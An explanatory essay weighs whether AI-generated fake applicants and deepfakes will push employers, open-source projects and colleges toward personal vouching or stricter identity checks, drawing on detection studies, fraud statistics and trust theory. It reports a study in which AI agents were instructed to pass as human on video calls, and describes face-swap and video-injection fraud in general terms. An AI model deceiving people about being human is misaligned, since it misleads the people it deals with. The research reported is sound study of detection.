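# Will synthetic identities push institutions back to trust based on personal networks?

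## Synthetic identities and the ways institutions decide whom to trust

A synthetic identity is a made-up person. Fraudsters assemble one from invented or stolen details, and many now add an AI-generated face, voice or work history. Impersonation, which is older, means pretending to be a particular real person, and AI has made that easier too. Employers, universities, publishers and public offices must decide whether to admit people they have never met. They have long relied on what a stranger can send them, such as a CV, certificate or letter, and more recently on video calls. As these become easier to fake, institutions may go back to asking people they know to vouch for newcomers. They may also tighten their impersonal checks, adopt cryptographic proof that an account belongs to one human being, or keep vouching but put it under written rules.

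In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) recounts that The Markup, an American news outlet, received more than 400 applications within twelve hours of advertising a single engineering job. Several applicants shared a phone number or an email address, and two entirely different résumés arrived under one name. Many applicants gave the same four-sentence answer when asked why they wanted the job. It paraphrased the outlet's About page and job advertisement, and a few applicants left in the words "ChatGPT says". One person claimed to have built The Markup's website.

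Another candidate looked better. Losowsky had a contact at a company on the man's résumé, who confirmed the employment and recommended him highly. But the candidate was evasive on the video call. He said that he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt freezing there that day, when the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. Losowsky later showed a screenshot to the contact, who replied that the candidate was definitely not the engineer his company had hired.

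Less than a day after posting the advertisement, Losowsky took it off three large job boards and turned to his own outreach. Few suspect applications came in after that. Meanwhile, scammers had copied the advertisement and were sending job seekers fake technical tests bearing the outlet's logo, then a fake contract and a request for financial details. Candidates have grown wary too. Gorick Ng, a career adviser at Harvard, says in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) that they now assume every posting is fake. Losowsky's experience comes from one hiring round at one small newsroom, but it is apparently not an isolated case. A second hiring manager, in *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop*, reports seeing almost everything on the list in every technical search of the past year.

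### Three questions about a stranger

An institution needs to know whether it is dealing with one real person, whether that person is who they claim to be, and whether they are able and honest enough for the purpose. People tend to treat these as one question, perhaps because meeting someone in person helps to answer all three, but someone can easily meet one requirement and fail another. The Markup's impostor was, as far as anyone can tell, a real man. A passport check might have exposed him, but it would not have shown his interviewer whether the genuine engineer wrote good code. North Korean remote workers who have taken jobs at American firms under false names may be quite capable of the work.

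AI weakens the answers in different ways. Where the doubt is whether there is one real human, the damage comes from large numbers of invented people. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many separate participants. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that such attacks are much older than today's AI, but that their dependence on human labour used to limit both their scale and their quality. According to the paper, software has since become cheap and harder to distinguish from a person in what it writes, how it looks on video and how it moves around websites. When a convincing fake costs a few cents instead of taking a week to build, one party can make enough of them to fill an inbox. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that Sybil attacks always remain possible unless some central authority certifies identities, a result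 restated in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). An open inbox has no such authority, which is why repeated phone numbers were among the best clues available at The Markup.

Confirming that a human is the person they claim to be means matching a body to a name, and AI can imitate another person's voice or face. A cloning service needs only a short recording to copy a voice, and other software can lay one person's face over another's on video. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a 2026 case in Japan in which a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew when the employer required attendance in person. Later checks linked the applicant's documents to a real executive.

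Ability and honesty are harder to observe than identity, so institutions look for signals, which are observable things that honest or able people can produce more easily than others. A signal carries information only while that difference lasts. For example, an engineer who cares about a newsroom's data projects might write a thoughtful letter about them in an hour, but an applicant sending out two hundred applications cannot spare an hour for each. Employers could once distinguish the two by whether they sent such a letter. They can't do so once a language model can write both letters in seconds, even if no one lies. Losowsky cites a report that 65% of job seekers use AI tools to find work, and many of them must be honest, so an employer cannot treat machine prose as evidence of fraud. Most readers could not identify it anyway. Porcelli cites an experiment in which 4,600 participants failed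 to pick out self-presentations that a language model had written.

### Where trust in strangers comes from

In *Production of Trust*, a study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, the sociologist Lynne Zucker (1986) distinguished three sources of trust. The first is past dealings. A buyer reorders from a supplier who delivered last year, and other buyers hear of the supplier's reputation. The second is shared characteristics, such as family, religion or ethnicity, which lead people to expect that they will understand one another. The third is formal institutions, including licences, professional certificates and intermediaries such as escrow agents, which let two parties do business without knowing anything about each other's past or background.

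Easily made fakes threaten these sources of trust unequally. Formal institutions are exposed because they work at a distance, through documents and images of documents. Shared characteristics are exposed too, now that a machine can produce the right accent and phrasing. Trust of this sort has also always shut out people who lacked the characteristic. Past dealings are harder to fabricate, because an applicant can invent a work history in seconds but cannot make a supposed former colleague remember it.

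Trust based on past dealings is hard to extend to large numbers of people. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security specialist Bruce Schneier makes a distinction similar to Zucker's between interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's morals and reputation, and social trust, which rests on laws and security technology. A friend can carry a parcel across town, but a worldwide parcel service needs social trust. People once needed a personal relationship with a banker to get a loan, and now an algorithm decides. Schneier grants that the rules behind social trust have bias built into them, but he still considers the scale they allow vital. If he is right, an institution that goes back to dealing only with people it knows will be safer but serve fewer people.

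A vouch tries to extend the trust built through past dealings to a newcomer. Someone the institution knows states that the newcomer is real or fit to be admitted. This is useful only if the institution has grounds to trust the person vouching, that person really knows the newcomer, and the newcomer who turns up is the one they had in mind. At The Markup, the third condition failed. The contact was honest and well informed, but he was describing a different man. He corrected the mistake as soon as he saw the newcomer's face.

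### How well people detect fakes

People generally cannot tell synthetic identities from real ones by sight or sound. If they could, much of the problem would be minor. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. That average leaves out a lot of detail, however, and newer experiments are more informative.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 American speakers and used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone each voice from the speaker's responses to two prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some clips might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, 100% of pairs of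 real clips from one speaker, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. In a separate experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them artificial, and labelled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

At those rates, an institution whose callers are mostly honest would suspect many more real people than clones. If 50 of every 1,000 callers were clones and staff judged voices as well as these listeners did, they would suspect about 340 callers, 310 of them real people, and miss 20 of the clones.

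The burden on honest callers also seems to be growing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares a 2021 online game with a newer version, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements of real recordings and of fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, against 72.9% in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before and have only grown more sceptical. But listeners may have become worse at telling real voices from fake ones, which would explain the results at least as well, because greater scepticism alone should have led them to catch more fakes. The comparison is rough, since the players selected themselves and the 2021 game used fakes from only 13 systems.

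Live video still helped people detect synthetic identities in the first half of 2026. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paid 200 people to hold a video call without telling them that the other party would be an AI agent. The agent was a language model with a synthetic voice and face, instructed to present itself as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised this within ten seconds, and 1% said they never had. The most common signs were unnatural movement and tone of voice. The agents also took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in face-to-face conversation in English.

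This is only weak reassurance, because the researchers asked people after the call how long they had taken to realise, and people may have flattered themselves. An interview impostor also doesn't need a machine that converses. He can do his own talking behind somebody else's face, and fakes of that kind fool people much more often, at least in recorded clips. In the viewer ratings for *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fake videos in several languages, clips from the two best face-swapping tools passed as real half the time. Keeping the original audio raised the success rate of one lip-synchronising tool from 38% to 63%, and of another from 27% to 67%. Viewers may also not know when to doubt themselves. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 79% of real clips and 72% of deepfakes correctly, and felt equally sure of both.

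Software is better than people at detecting some kinds of fake and worse at others. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that algorithms could spot fake photographs of faces with up to 97% accuracy, while people did no better than chance. With video, the algorithms did no better than chance, and people were right about two-thirds of the time. For voices, Müller and Choong's own detector reached 94.5%, but they warn that such detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of fake.

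In nearly all these experiments people judge strangers, but a voucher is supposed to know the newcomer. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether familiarity helps people recognise someone in a text chat. Friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with two hidden participants and had to say which was the researcher. In 20 rounds, one participant was the researcher and the other was an AI system that drew on ten years of the researcher's messages. The judges chose correctly 13 times. In 10 more rounds, the system competed against another friend imitating the researcher, and the judges picked the system 7 times. With so few rounds, neither result is reliably different from chance. The chats also had set topics, partly to prevent questions about shared memories, which are a friend's best test. The paper cites another experiment in which imitations were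 far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances. Familiarity probably helps, but a voucher who has only exchanged messages with the newcomer should not rely on it too heavily.

### What the official fraud totals cover

Nobody knows how often such fakes succeed. The closest thing to an official American count is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a tally of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, with losses up 26% from 2024. Of these totals, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses are labeled "AI related", or about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the money. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

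The label means only that a complaint mentions AI. It therefore includes people who wrongly suspected AI and misses victims who never noticed it; the FBI thinks many do not realise how far AI may be involved. The AI-related figures for employment fraud are tiny, at 691 complaints and $12.6 million, and they mostly describe a different crime from the one at The Markup. The FBI defines employment fraud as a worker believing a job is legitimate and losing money or laundering it, so a company that hires an invented engineer does not fit. The bureau does mention applicants who fake their voices in online interviews, and adds that the direct losses seem small because the applicants usually want access to a private network. Losses from a stolen database or a planted backdoor may never appear in the employment figures.

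The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to account for victims who do not report their losses. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, and the estimate is only as accurate as that multiplier. Even a perfect multiplier would miss much of the harm that fake applicants do to employers. The Markup did not hire its impostor and reported no financial loss, but its editor spent hours reading applications from people who may not have existed.

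## The case that institutions will go back to personal vouching

The editor at The Markup lost hours to applications that took their senders almost no effort. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve, have the same problem. They must read each proposed change before accepting it, and a language model can now write a plausible one in seconds. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and now develops a program called Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that turns contributors away until somebody the project trusts has vouched for them. Posting as mitchellh, he wrote that AI had "eliminated the natural barrier to entry" that let projects trust by default. In an interview from the same month, *Mitchell Hashimoto's new way of writing code* (2026), he described the approach more bluntly as "default deny and you must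 get trust".

The barrier was the effort of contributing. Before proposing a change, people had to read the code, find the problem and write a fix, and those who took that trouble mostly meant well. This effort worked as a security check, though nobody had designed it as one. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026), a short notice of the tool, describes a flood of worthless AI-generated contributions now that contributing takes so little effort.

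Career advisers make a similar argument about jobs. The Job Insiders' *The Surprising Stat That Proves AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired*, which the University at Buffalo reposted for its students, calls referrals "the last truly HUMAN signal". It argues that employers rely more on people they know because they distrust online applicants, who may not even be real. *State of the software engineering jobs market, 2025, part 2* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with 30 hiring managers and 3 recruiters, reports that referred candidates are generally much better than inbound applicants. One engineering manager in India explained that a referrer knows the company and how it operates.

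Economists and sociologists worked out most of the reasoning behind these remarks decades before language models existed. Their versions are more exact and show where the argument is weak.

### When effort stops carrying information

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. Employers cannot see how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, so they must guess from visible traits. Spence used "indices" for traits applicants cannot change, such as race or sex, and "signals" for those they can acquire with money, time or effort, such as education. He reasoned that a signal must take less money, time or effort for good applicants to acquire, because otherwise everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

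In Spence's own example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the first kind y and the second kind y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers who reach y\* net 2 − y\*, which is less than 1 if y\* is more than 1, so they don't get the education. More productive workers net 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is less than 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, the workers' choices separate the two kinds and keep confirming the employer's expectations.

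The same reasoning applies to a polished job application that a language model lets workers produce at a tenth of the cost. If the costs fall to y/10 for less productive workers and y/20 for more productive ones, the employer can still tell them apart by asking for ten times as much, since any threshold between 10 and 20 works. But if the language model makes the cost the same for both kinds of worker, say y/10, no threshold separates them, because the less productive ones stay out only if it is above 10 and the more productive ones take part only if it is below 10. The employer then can't tell which workers are worth 2 and has to pay everyone the average, which is 1.5 if the two kinds are equally common.

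If applications only become easier to write, an employer can ask for more. But if they become equally easy for strong and weak applicants, asking for more only produces longer applications to read. Hashimoto's maintainers have the same problem. They could demand a careful explanation with every proposed change, but a model will write one as easily for careless contributors as for careful ones.

AI has also turned some of Spence's indices into signals. Applicants used to have no choice about the face that appeared on a video call, so it was an index. Face-swapping software now lets them change it for little money or effort, which makes it a signal.

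### Mimics

Spence's weaker applicants are real people applying under their own names, whereas someone who builds a synthetic identity wants the institution to mistake it for a person it would trust. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach analysed this kind of deception in a chapter that Cook summarises in *Trust in Society*. They distinguish the primary problem of trust, which is whether to trust a person to do something, from the secondary problem, which is whether to trust the person's signs of trustworthiness. A mimic displays these signs without being trustworthy.

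Some signs of trustworthiness are hard to mimic because a mimic cannot afford them. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee. Dealers who know their cars are bad would lose too much on repairs to offer one.

Where no such sign is available, honest people suffer because of the mimics. Gambetta studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who must decide quickly whether the person hailing them is a safe passenger. In Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021), he recalls that even Black drivers in New York would not pick up young Black people, for whom it was too hard to prove that they were real passengers. Real engineers whose applications look just like machine-made ones have a similar problem, which a personal vouch would solve if they know someone who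 can give one.

In the model in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), the amount of mimicry and the effort put into detecting it depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that checking an applicant costs an employer $50, admitting a fake costs $5,000, and the check catches every fake. Checking then saves money only when more than one applicant in 100 is fake. Below that level employers stop checking and fakes become more common, and above it employers check and fakes become rarer, so the share of fakes settles near 1%, however much the fakers stand to gain. If the check catches only half of the fakes, the share settles near 2%, and if it catches one in ten, near 10%.

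The paper concludes more generally that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics. Moderately accurate detection may keep mimicry rare even when the stakes are as high as they are in a genocide. This weakens the case for vouching, because an institution may be able to keep fakes rare with a mediocre check that still admits strangers. Even if the check caught only half of them, about the rate at which viewers caught the best face-swapped clips, the employer in this example would face only 2% fakes. Vouching is more useful where a check catches almost nothing, or where checking takes a lot of time or money compared with the harm it prevents. Unpaid maintainers may well be in that position, since their check is reading that they have no time to do.

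### What a relationship adds

Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, ranked the information that people use when deciding whom to deal with. A general reputation for reliability is the weakest kind. Word from a trusted informant who has dealt with the person is better, and one's own past dealings are better still. He gave four reasons for ranking those highest:

- The information is cheap.
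- It is detailed, and one knows it to be accurate.
- People who hope for more business have a financial motive to behave well.
- People who deal with each other for a long time often come to expect honesty of each other for reasons that have nothing to do with money.

A vouch belongs in the middle of this ranking. The newcomer has no history with the institution, but the person vouching does, and can damage that record by vouching carelessly.

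Granovetter also argued that contracts and similar safeguards substitute for trust without producing it, and give any rational person a motive to find clever ways around them. An institution that relies entirely on such safeguards can expect increasingly ingenious deceit. His argument concerns contracts and company hierarchies, but it fits document checks well, since each improvement in the checks gives forgers a reason to make better forgeries.

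Vouching still partly meets Spence's condition, because a vouch is easier for honest applicants to get than for fake ones. An experienced engineer can get a former colleague to speak up with one phone call, while whoever runs an invented engineer has to deceive or pay somebody the employer already trusts. But a vouch is also hard to get for honest people who have just arrived in a country or a profession, so it separates the well connected from everyone else, including those honest newcomers.

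Relationships give more protection when the people in them also know one another. The sociologist James Coleman called this network closure, and his *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) describes how it helps build obligations and norms. His example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants exchange valuable stones on a handshake. Granovetter explains that they can do this because they watch one another closely and news of cheating spreads fast. A merchant who cheats one buyer risks losing the others too.

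*The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) explains why two people with acquaintances in common have better grounds for trusting each other. Those acquaintances see how the two treat each other, so both are more careful to protect their reputations with people they will deal with later. Burt quotes Coleman's stronger claim that reputation "cannot arise in an open structure". Coleman also pointed to rotating-credit associations, whose members pay into a common fund and take turns receiving a payout. Anyone paid early could disappear with the money, so he thought such a group could not exist unless its members were highly trustworthy.

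An inbound application comes from outside any such circle. If an employer catches a fake, the person behind it can start again under another name, and nobody whose opinion matters to that person hears about it. Hashimoto hopes software projects can build some closure by sharing their lists, so that vouching for or denouncing a person in one project has effects in others.

Burt replies to Coleman that closed networks are poor sources of new information. He compares two people, James and Robert, who have the same number of strong and weak ties. James's contacts all belong to one group and know much the same things. Robert's contacts reach into three groups, so he hears of more opportunities, and earlier. The evidence Burt reviews, much of it about senior managers, indicates that people gain more from linking separate groups than from belonging to a tight one, although closure can help a group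 use what its members bring in.

Ten referrals from one close-knit team may give an employer little more information than two or three. The team will also tend to miss good candidates whom none of its members has met. An institution that admits only people its members know may keep out fakes but do its work worse.

Network closure can also hurt honest people. Burt reports that it is as strongly associated with distrust and character assassination as with trust. The channels that spread news of a cheat can also spread slander, which matters for any system that lets members denounce people as well as vouch for them.

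Granovetter himself warned that trust makes larger frauds possible. Embezzlers, for instance, need colleagues who trust them with the accounts. In one of his examples, the owner of a diamond company was cheating a finance firm with invoices for sales that had never happened, and needed his accounting staff to cooperate. When one of them turned state's evidence, he hired someone to murder her and her assistant. The killer also shot dead three CBS technicians who came to help. Granovetter stressed that such cases are rare and credited this to the force of personal relations. But the finance firm's trust in its client did not protect it from his invented customers.

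### A worked example

An invented example shows how useful a vouch might be. An organisation receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them fake. It can screen applicants with a video interview, which 95% of real applicants pass. Before deepfakes, 10% of fake applicants also passed, and now 80% do. Or it can require a vouch from someone it knows, which one in five real applicants can get, compared with one in 500 fake ones.

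| Check | Real applicants who pass | Fakes who pass | Fakes among those who pass | Real applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview before deepfakes | 8,550 | 100 | 1.2% | 450 |
| Interview with deepfakes | 8,550 | 800 | 8.6% | 450 |
| Vouch | 1,800 | 2 | 0.11% | 7,200 |

The share of fakes among the people admitted depends on how much more likely a real applicant is to pass than a fake. Nine real people apply for every fake. The old interview passed real people 9.5 times as often as fakes, so about 86 real people got in for every fake. With deepfakes, real people pass only 1.2 times as often, and the ratio falls to about 11 to one, barely better than admitting everybody. Real people are 100 times as likely as fakes to have someone vouch for them, so requiring a vouch raises the ratio to 900 to one.

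The advantage of a vouch over an interview grows as fakes become more common. If half of all applicants were fake, about 46% of those who passed the interview would be fakes, compared with about 1% of those with a vouch. This is the best argument Hashimoto and the career advisers have, if they are right about how common fakes will become.

The last column shows that requiring a vouch shuts out 80% of the real applicants, sixteen times as many as the interview does. A company with one vacancy can still choose among 1,800 real candidates, though it may never find out that the best one was among the other 7,200. But an office that pays unemployment benefits cannot turn away four out of five people entitled to them. The case for vouching is therefore much stronger for institutions that select a few people than for those that must serve everyone who qualifies.

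### What the argument assumes

The result for vouching depends heavily on the assumption that only one fake in 500 can get a vouch. If one in 50 can, 20 fakes get through alongside the 1,800 real applicants, and the share of fakes rises to 1.1%. That is about what the interview achieved before deepfakes, and the organisation would still be turning away 7,200 real people. Nobody knows the true figure, but it cannot be zero, as The Markup found when an honest contact recommended an engineer whose name someone else was using. Granovetter noted that confidence tricksters make a living by simulating relationships, sometimes for long periods.

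The argument also assumes that the voucher can judge whatever the institution needs to know. A voucher may be certain that a friend exists but wrong about how well the friend writes software. The example counts only fakes, so it doesn't measure ability. Career advisers' evidence does not settle this either. The Job Insiders' claim that a referral is now worth twenty times an online application, up from much less a decade ago, compares a 2016 report from one recruiting-software company with a 2025 report from another. The two companies may count differently or have different customers. Even a real increase might show only that employers have come to favour referrals, whether or not the people referred are better.

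Institutions must also choose vouching over the alternatives, and some have little reason to. Orosz did not find that AI was the main cause of the strange state of the job market. One recruiter he cites fills most vacancies by approaching candidates on LinkedIn, which avoids the flood of applications without personal vouching.

Asking newcomers for proof of good faith can also backfire. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran trust games in Britain, Russia and Switzerland in which some players could pay to signal that they were trustworthy. The chance to signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. The researchers attribute this to the many players who behaved honestly even though they stood to gain by cheating, which left less for a signal to reveal. A project whose contributors are mostly honest may gain little from a vouching rule, and the rule might put some of them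 off.

It is also unclear how far institutions ever moved away from personal trust. Lynne Zucker's history suggests that formal institutions replaced much of the personal trust that people used to rely on. Granovetter thought that modernisation had changed less than this, and that business between firms had always been full of personal ties. If he was right, many institutions never stopped relying on people they knew. Evidence of a return would therefore have to show that vouching has grown since fakes became cheap to make, not just that it is common today.

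## The case that institutions will tighten impersonal identity checks instead

Anyone who pays into a pension or takes a prescribed drug depends on strangers whom nobody they know could vouch for. The sociologist Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, accepted that people would rather deal with those they know, but argued that they often can't. An insurance fund protects its members by pooling the money of many strangers, so a member who insisted on knowing everyone involved would lose the protection. A friendly local broker changes little, because the broker still passes the customer's money to firms that neither of them knows.

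Contracts don't fill the gap either. Few people could write a contract specifying what a surgeon should do, or judge the surgery afterwards. They rely on what Shapiro called guardians of trust, such as licensing boards, auditors, inspectors, credit-rating firms and insurers. When people deal with strangers, these guardians handle tasks that people would handle themselves among acquaintances. Licensing boards choose whom to admit, inspectors keep watch, and insurers pay when something goes wrong.

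On this view, institutions flooded with synthetic identities will tighten impersonal identity checks, because relying on acquaintances would exclude most of the people they serve. In the invented organisation with 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them fake, requiring a vouch let in 1,800 real applicants and 2 fakes. An identity check that passes 95% of real applicants and 2% of fakes would let in 8,550 real applicants and 20 fakes. About 0.23% of those admitted would be fake, compared with 0.11% under vouching. Vouching would keep out 18 more fakes but turn away 6,750 more real people. The argument depends on whether an impersonal check can still pass only about 2% of fakes.

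### How Americans came to deal with strangers

Zucker's history of the American economy between 1840 and 1920 describes an earlier crisis of trust that ended in new institutions. According to Shapiro, Zucker attributed the crisis to three changes. Immigration and internal migration brought together people with different customs. Trade reached across longer distances and between groups that had little contact with one another. Businesses opened, failed and changed hands so quickly that past dealings became a poor guide to future ones.

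In Zucker's account, credentials, regulation and insurance largely replaced personal acquaintance as a basis for trust, and trust became something a business could sell. Credit reporting was one such business. Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant whose family firm had stopped paying its debts in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency, now Dun & Bradstreet, in 1841. Its correspondents, many of them small-town lawyers, reported on the means, habits and character of local shopkeepers, and wholesalers paid to consult the reports before shipping goods on credit. The correspondents supplied personal knowledge, as someone vouching for a friend does, but one lawyer's opinion now served every subscriber, and a shopkeeper no longer needed a friend in New York to get credit there.

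American Protestant sects did something similar without charging for it. In Max Weber's account, which Shapiro cites, they investigated a candidate's moral worth, imposed a period of probation and then voted on admission. The resulting certificate of membership secured credit even from strangers outside the sect.

The public did not trust every new institution at first. In 1823 the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company collected $696 from life insurance but almost $70,000 from managing money in trust. Shapiro takes these figures from the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who found that people thought life insurance was hazardous.

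A larger weakness in the comparison with synthetic identities is that forgers now fake the kinds of licences and credit reports that gave nineteenth-century Americans the information they lacked about strangers. Institutions would have to replace checks that have stopped working, and do it faster than Americans built the originals, because an editor who receives 400 applications in a day cannot wait for a new profession to organise.

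### Genoa and the Maghribi traders

*On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, by the economic historian Avner Greif, helps to explain why a closed network may stop growing even when its members can see better partners outside. It compares two groups of medieval merchants. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and the Genoese traded in the same area in the twelfth. Both sent goods overseas to agents, who could embezzle them.

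According to Greif, Maghribi merchants formed a closed network in which they shared news about agents, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated another member. A Genoese merchant would dismiss an agent who cheated him but did not expect other merchants to care.

A simplified version of Greif's model, with invented numbers, shows how shared punishment lowers the wage needed to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent can steal 100 once or stay honest and earn a yearly wage, and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. If nobody will ever hire a thief, as in the Maghribi arrangement, a wage of 10 is enough, because a lifetime of such wages is worth 100 today. If other merchants ignore the theft, and a dismissed agent has an even chance of finding a new post each year, the wage has to be 55.

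But relying on gossip is cheap only inside the group. Suppose a Maghribi merchant is considering an agent from another closed community, where there is an even chance that merchants would overlook a theft from an outsider and keep employing the thief at a wage of 10. The Maghribi merchant would then have to pay about 14 to keep the agent honest, and would do better to hire a member of his own group unless the outsider is worth at least 4 a year more. Genoese merchants had no such reason to avoid outsiders, since the wages they paid never depended on gossip.

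The surviving records fit this account. Greif reports that the Maghribis expanded by sending their own people abroad, and did not use other Jewish traders as agents even when they thought it would be very profitable. In the contracts of one Genoese notary from 1154 to 1164, at least 18% of the money sent abroad through agents went to or with non-Genoese. Poor men could also rise in Genoa. A noble merchant hired Ansaldo Baialardo in 1156, and by 1158 Ansaldo had built up 142 lire by reinvesting his earnings, more than three and a half times the price of a house.

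Genoese merchants needed a substitute for gossip because, in the fuller version of Greif's model, no wage they could afford keeps agents honest when a thief can set up as a merchant with the stolen goods. During the twelfth century the Genoese replaced handshake contracts with registered ones and established permanent courts. *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* describes a halfway stage in Europe, when merchant towns disciplined members who cheated outsiders and helped unknown merchants prove who they were. Growing trade undermined this arrangement, and in some places state law that held individuals responsible gradually replaced it.

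Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) dispute the Maghribi half of the comparison in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a closed coalition existed, that the traders used courts as well as reputation, much as Europeans did, and that the traders' network of trusted associates had no clear membership.

Greif (2012) replies in *The Maghribi traders* that he never denied the Maghribis used courts, and that the question is how much the courts did to keep agents honest. In one disputed case, a merchant in Egypt appealed to a court several times against his agent in Tunisia without result, while traders who heard of the accusation withheld money they owed the agent. Greif also finds only four lawsuits over agents in Jewish courts among the studies his critics cite. He quotes Edwards and Ogilvie as saying that the surviving documents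 are too unrepresentative to show how important the courts were.

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, even the Maghribi traders, the standard example of a trading network, relied on formal enforcement, which helps the case for impersonal checks. But that would also remove the contrast that was supposed to show the disadvantages of closed networks. The Maghribis' later fate doesn't show those disadvantages either, because they stopped trading for political reasons.

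### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro's article is mainly about a weakness that formal institutions also have. Guardians are usually strangers too, and customers who can't judge a company can't judge its auditor either. She notes that some accounting firms earned at least half their revenue from one client, so an honest bad report could ruin them. Some swindlers sought out inspections, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a pass impressed customers. Others reassured investors with a guarantee from an insurance company they had set up themselves.

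Shapiro answers the question of who guards the guardians with "Trust does." When a guardian fails, people usually add another above it, which can fail in the same ways. Stricter rules that remove officials' discretion prevent them from abusing it, but also from using it well.

An employer that buys identity checks from a verification company cannot easily see how many fakes the company lets through. A fake that does get through may be more dangerous than it would have been without the check, because staff who would have been wary of an unknown applicant stop looking. Shapiro thought most guardians resisted temptation, and she did not conclude that people would stop trusting strangers. She treated the persistence of impersonal trust as something that still needed explaining.

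### What each part of an identity check adds

The main American standard for identity proofing is SP 800-63-4, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2025. An organisation that follows it works out which person the applicant claims to be, checks that the applicant's evidence is genuine and matches reliable records, and then checks that the applicant is that person. NIST defines three increasingly demanding identity assurance levels (IALs).

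| Level | What it requires | What it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Details that match reliable records, and some link to the applicant, such as a code sent to a phone number on file | Attacks on a large scale, including synthetic identities |
| IAL2 | More evidence and a firmer link, such as a match between the applicant's face and the photograph on a document | Simple forgery, stolen documents and some targeted attacks |
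| IAL3 | A session on site with a trained agent, and a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | Skilled forgery and highly targeted attacks |

Checking documents against records can expose a wholly invented person, because that person appears in no official register, but it does much less against someone who uses a real person's stolen details. Matching faces helps there, because a thief who has bought a name, a birth date and a Social Security number usually does not look like the victim. But a remote check relies on the applicant's own device to capture the face. An attacker can swap faces or feed the software a prepared video instead of live camera footage, and the 2025 version of the standard added requirements against both.

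In-person checks remove the applicant's device from the process, which is why some employers have returned to face-to-face interviews. Someone can still bring a forged card or pay another person to appear in their place. But one fraudster cannot pose as two hundred people at a counter in an afternoon, so in-person checks are especially useful against Sybil attacks. NIST also provides for referees to help applicants who lack the usual documents. Even IAL3, NIST's highest level of identity assurance, establishes only who someone is, though that may be all a college with open admission needs to know.

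### California's fake students

California's 116 community colleges have had to try most of these checks on a large scale. After classes moved online during the pandemic, more people applied only to get financial aid. According to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026), the state suspected that about 20% of applicants were fake in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. In the Los Rios district around Sacramento, officials suspected that 64% of applications from January to March 2025 were fake, even though the state's portal had already filtered them.

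The colleges were easy to exploit because they had tried to make joining easy. Applying cost nothing, and tuition was free for low-income students. Applicants signed an affidavit that their details were true, and few districts checked those details online. Once enrolled, a student could collect thousands of dollars for living costs. CalMatters also reports that scammers often applied in large batches, sometimes of several hundred, using real addresses and Social Security numbers. Many of the fake students were therefore more like stolen identities than invented ones, and checking their details against records would have found nothing wrong.

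The colleges began with software that uses AI to flag suspicious applications. In summer 2025 the state chancellor's office negotiated a discount on one such program, from N2N Services, and about two-thirds of the colleges had adopted it by May 2026. In San Diego, staff also screened applications by hand twice a week and asked the people they flagged to prove their identity in person or on Zoom. One student showed a valid-looking ID that matched the face on the screen, but staff remained suspicious because the student seemed to log in from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next.

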